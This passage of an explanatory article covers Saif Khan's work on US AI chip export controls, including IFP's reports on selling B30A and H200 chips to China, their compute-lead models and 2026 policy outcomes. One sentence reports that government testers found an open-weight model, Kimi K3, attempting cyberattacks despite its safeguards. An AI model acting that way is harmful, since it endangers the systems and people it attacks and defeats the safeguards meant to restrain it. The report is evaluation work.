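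Khan also said that BIS would regularly survey American AI developers about how they built and secured advanced models. According to ARI, the executive order used the Defense Production Act to make such reporting mandatory. Senator Cruz objected in a July 2024 letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that Congress had "never expressly enacted" these requirements and that critics expected them to stifle new companies. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2025). The repeal removed the basis for the surveys.

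Khan told the committee that the October 2023 update to the export controls aimed to limit access to computing power, and through it "the proliferation and development of next generation models and military AI capabilities". Estevez had defended the 2022 rules mainly by pointing to weapons and surveillance. Khan named next-generation AI models as a target in their own right, which helps explain why the controls covered civilian buyers.

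In 2024 BIS restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and added 140 companies to the Entity List. The Trump administration later reconsidered which AI chips China could buy, but also tightened some export controls. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November 2026 Commerce restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries. Wang (2026) noted in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the Commerce Secretary had wide discretion over which buyers would face extra safeguards.

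Commerce's plan for cloud computing resembled a proposal in Khan's 2021 brief. Khan said the department was drafting a rule that would make cloud companies verify their customers and notify the government about foreign customers developing advanced AI. Commerce published the proposed rule in January 2024. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* describes later work on another rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely.

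Committee members had other priorities. The Republican chair and senior Democrat both pressed for a national privacy law, according to Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Holds First AI Hearing* (2023).

Finally, Khan promised a study of open model weights. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model. Commerce's telecommunications agency would ask the public about the benefits and risks of releasing them and report the following summer. It published the report in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor the risks but not restrict releases for now. Two years later, CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Khanna's letter, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

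## At the Institute for Progress: whether to sell advanced AI chips to China

After leaving the Commerce Department, Khan joined the Institute for Progress (IFP) as a Distinguished Technology Fellow. IFP listed him in September 2025 and July 2026, but neither listing gives his starting date. Caleb Watney co-founded the think tank in 2022 to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress. Watney later moved to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which describes itself as an early supporter of IFP. According to its *Team* page, IFP has several funders, including Coefficient Giving, and does not accept donations from companies or foreign governments. Coefficient Giving was also the founding funder of CSET, where Khan worked earlier.

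Khan's two main reports at IFP are about whether the United States should sell China advanced AI chips. He wrote both with Georgia Adamson, Tao Burga and Tim Fist. Burga is a technology fellow at IFP, and Fist directs its work on emerging technology. According to ITIF's *Tim Fist*, Fist used to work at an AI hardware company and is researching AI chip security for a doctorate at Oxford.

### The B30A

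In October 2025, the current generation of chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, was called Blackwell, and the previous one Hopper. The Trump administration was reportedly considering letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip. Khan and his coauthors argued against this in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, published by the Institute for Progress on 25 October.

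Nvidia's flagship, the B300, has two processors and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processors and feeds them data quickly. Processor speed usually limits how fast a model can be trained, while memory speed usually limits how fast a finished model can run. The B30A would reportedly have one processor and four stacks, giving it half the B300's performance at about half the price.

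Developers link thousands of chips into clusters, so a buyer who cannot get one B300 can use two B30As. The authors therefore cared less about the speed of one chip than about performance per dollar. They estimated that a B30A cluster would need twice as much networking hardware as an equally powerful B300 cluster, and that its owner would spend 10% more on servers but about a fifth less on energy. Overall, the B30A cluster would cost 24% more, which they rounded to 20%. They thought Chinese state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

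The B30A would also far exceed the existing limits, scoring about 30,000 on the BIS scale of processing power, where controls could start at 1,600. Its score would be more than 12 times that of the H20, the best American AI chip then available in China.

### How the model works

The authors then estimated how much compute each country would gain in 2026, measured in B300-equivalents (the performance of one B300). They projected that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000. They assumed that American buyers would get 75% of the American chips that did not go to China and that other countries would get the rest.

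With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 0.75 × 6.89 million, or 5.17 million, which is 31 times China's 167,000.

Khan and his co-authors based their smuggling scenario on an estimate by the think tank CNAS that 140,000 AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, about 4% of American output by performance. The same share in 2026 would be 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than China's own production. China's total would rise to 443,000 and the American lead would fall to 11.7.

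This result assumes that supply is elastic, meaning manufacturers can make extra chips for China without leaving other buyers short. If supply is inelastic, each chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

| Scenario for 2026 | American-designed chips reaching China | China's total, in B300-equivalents | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | None | 0.17 million | 31 | 31 |
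| Smuggling only | 4% of planned US output | 0.44 million | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative exports | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.30 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline exports | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.12 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive exports | 45% of all US companies' planned output | 3.27 million | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The report gives 31% as the share of planned output in the aggressive elastic case, but that would produce a lead of 2.2. The printed lead of 1.6 requires 45%. The 31% appears to be China's share of the total after manufacturers expand production, since 45 is 31% of 145.

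The size of Chinese purchases affects the results much more than elasticity does, and it is the least certain input because neither the 26% nor the 45% figure measures demand for the B30A. The 26% is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 45% comes from a different industry, chipmaking equipment, in which several companies earned well over 40% of their revenue in China in 2024, when Chinese fabs were stockpiling.

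The headline ratio of 31 is also sensitive to the estimate of China's small domestic output. That estimate averages two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents, and adds 50% for other Chinese designers. Using the lower forecast instead of the average would raise the ratio to about 56, and using the higher one would reduce it to about 22. This uncertainty hardly matters once China imports more than a million B300-equivalents.

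In November 2025, the administration decided not to export the B30A. This matched the report's recommendation, but there is no public evidence that the report influenced the decision.

### The H200 and Nvidia's thirtyfold claim

The next proposal was to sell China the H200, the best Hopper chip. On 7 December 2025, the same four authors published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* with the Institute for Progress. They pointed out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

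They estimated that an H200 cluster for training would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster. The inputs in the two reports allow a direct comparison with the B30A:

| Cost | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | B30A cluster, relative to B300 | H200 cluster, relative to B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 1.23 |
| Networking | 19% | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 1.52 |
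| Total | 100% | 1.24 | 1.45 |

The unrounded premiums are 24% and 45%, so the older chip's extra disadvantage is smaller than the rounded figures of 20% and 50% suggest.

Nvidia's marketing gave a very different impression. The company advertised its GB200 Blackwell system as 30 times better than the H200 at running models, which would make the H200 a minor concession. The authors argued that this figure combined the best case for Blackwell with the worst case for Hopper, and they divided it by three factors:

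- Nvidia had Blackwell calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 with 8-bit numbers. Fewer bits make calculations faster but less exact, and AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's 4-bit speed at scale. Removing this advantage divides the claim by 2.
- Nvidia's test needed fast links among many chips, and the H200 had them only in groups of eight. Better links would divide the claim by another 3.5.
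- H200s are cheaper, so a buyer can afford more of them, which divides the claim by 2.5.

Together the factors come to 17.5, which reduces the thirtyfold figure to 1.7. The second factor is the least certain. Nvidia once advertised switches that could link 256 Hopper chips but no longer appears to sell such a system, and IFP could only speculate that Chinese engineers might restore this capability. Without it, industry experts told IFP, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective at running a typical large "mixture-of-experts" model, in which only part of the model works on each request. Many leading models are of this type, so Blackwell's advantage for commercial services could be substantial, though far less than thirtyfold.

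### How far H200 sales would reduce the lead

The treatment of 4-bit numbers also changed the estimate of the American lead. The BIS scale, used in October, gives the B300 full credit for its 4-bit speed. Measured at 8 bits, Chinese chips count for 50% more relative to the B300, and the lead without exports or smuggling falls from 31 to about 20.6. If American companies learned to use 4-bit calculation widely, about 70% of their new compute would become three times as fast, which would multiply their total by 2.4 and raise the lead to 49. The report therefore gives a range of 21 to 49.

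For unlimited H200 sales, the authors assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios but get only 70% as much compute for the money, apart from some subsidies. They also assumed that China would keep smuggling Blackwells.

The report's summary gives a range of 6.7 to 1.2 for the resulting American lead in newly produced compute. The body gives 4.0 to 1.3 with 8-bit calculation and 6.7 to 2.1 with 4-bit calculation, so the lowest estimate is either 1.2 or 1.3. One sentence in the body attributes the 4.0 to 1.3 range to widespread 4-bit use. This must be a mistake, since only the side with plenty of Blackwells gains much from 4-bit calculation. Neither error changes the conclusion that very large sales could nearly eliminate the lead.

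### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that bans help Chinese chipmakers. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he told Congress in December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to build its own industry. He has also argued that sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, much as Khan did in his CSET papers when he recommended selling chips for civilian use. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome, since Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

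Khan and his coauthors replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, whatever Nvidia did. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's compute without taking a customer away from Huawei. Five estimates put Huawei's 2025 output at 1% to 4% of American production. Only 5% to 20% of its AI chips were reportedly usable, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells.

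Memory was even scarcer. The authors calculated that China's HBM production in 2026 would be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's best chips, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. Their model assumed China would make three times as many chips, so the rest would need stockpiled or smuggled memory. Every Huawei AI chip that outside analysts were known to have taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The authors thought China might not yet be making such chips domestically in volume.

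They also considered a subtler version of Huang's argument, that a ban would make leading Chinese developers improve Huawei's unreliable software. They answered that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips, and that the company failed to complete a training run as a result. They added that better software would be of little use without enough chips to run it on.

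This reply is strong for the next year or two but weaker over a decade, because it depends on controls on chipmaking machines continuing to hold back Chinese fabs. The authors acknowledged this and recommended banning all sales to China of immersion lithography machines that can make AI chips, including older models that ASML could still sell to most Chinese buyers. They also wanted HBM sellers to check their customers more carefully.

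A separate objection to a ban is that Nvidia would lose sales, but how serious this is depends on whether factories can make more chips. If they are already at capacity, a ban costs Nvidia little because other customers will take the chips, while exports leave American buyers with fewer. If factories can expand, exports to China don't reduce American supply, and a ban costs Nvidia real revenue. The economic case for a ban is therefore stronger when supply is tight, and by late 2026 manufacturing capacity and memory supplies were struggling to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

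The two sides also disagree about how AI will develop. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* traces much of the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Even a short delay for China is valuable if this process soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, but access to China's market matters more if progress is gradual and China has time to catch up. Khan coauthored CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on automating AI research, according to the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026). The Hopper report also suggested that a lead in compute for running models could become crucial if AI systems did more of the research.

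Rhodium modelled the installed stock of compute, including what Chinese companies can reach remotely, whereas IFP counted one year's new chips. Rhodium estimated that strict enforcement and an end to H200 licences would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how quickly China expanded its chipmaking. Export controls could therefore widen the lead considerably for a few years, but Chinese production would matter more later. Wessner (2026) likewise argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment in innovation.

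A middle position is to allow sales but cap the total. The Blackwell report cites a White House AI adviser who said in October 2025 that the administration would approve only less advanced chips, in quantities that preserved the American lead. Under the model, China could import about 350,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 if the United States is to keep a tenfold lead and supply is elastic. Smuggling at the 2024 rate would account for 276,000 of them, so a cap on legal sales would do little to limit China's total imports without good enforcement.

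### What happened in 2026

On 8 December 2025, the day after the Hopper report came out, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to JD Supra, the new policy covered chips scoring below 21,000 on the BIS scale. The H200 qualified with a score of about 15,800, but the B30A would not have.

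Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in an agency statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that BIS still presumed that it would deny exports to China from third countries. H200s made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where the government could collect a 25% import duty.

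Nvidia delivered few chips to China at first. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reported in late August that Nvidia had made its first deliveries but still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. The US government had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

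Beijing had been the main obstacle, restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Chinese officials had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

At the $40,000 to $55,000 per chip that the Hopper report cited for 2025, the autumn quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would equal 44,000 to 60,000 H200s. That is about 2% to 3% of the roughly 2 million chips implied by even the smallest of the report's unrestricted export scenarios. Adding all the chips in Hong Kong would bring the total to about a third. The approval did not cause the collapse in the American lead that unlimited sales might have caused.

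The authors had presented scenarios rather than predicting how many chips China would buy. But they expected Chinese companies to have strong incentives to buy H200s in bulk, and in October they had written that Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be brief or shrink. Chinese companies wanted more compute, but their government kept restricting imports. The authors were right that Beijing would protect demand for domestic chips regardless of American policy. That also counts against Huang's hope of keeping China dependent, since Beijing was turning away chips that Washington had approved.

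Smuggling is harder to measure. After eleven hours of questioning, Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said in his defence that the company had not known (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Senators from both parties then asked him about smuggling and sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission supports including smuggling in the model, but does not show whether 4% is the right figure.

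IFP's model also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The administration addressed this in the November 2026 rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Because of smuggling risks, the rule also adds licensing requirements for five countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned businesses there.

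### Rare earths and other work

IFP also credits Khan with *How to Implement an Operation Warp Speed for Rare Earths*, published on 21 October 2025. The report, named after the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, proposes a government-wide effort to secure supplies of the metals. In 2021, Khan had considered a Chinese cutoff of rare earths a limited threat.

The Financial Times and Foreign Affairs both cited the Hopper report's analysis of H200 exports, according to IFP's January 2026 newsletter. The report was still Khan's latest on IFP's website in July 2026.
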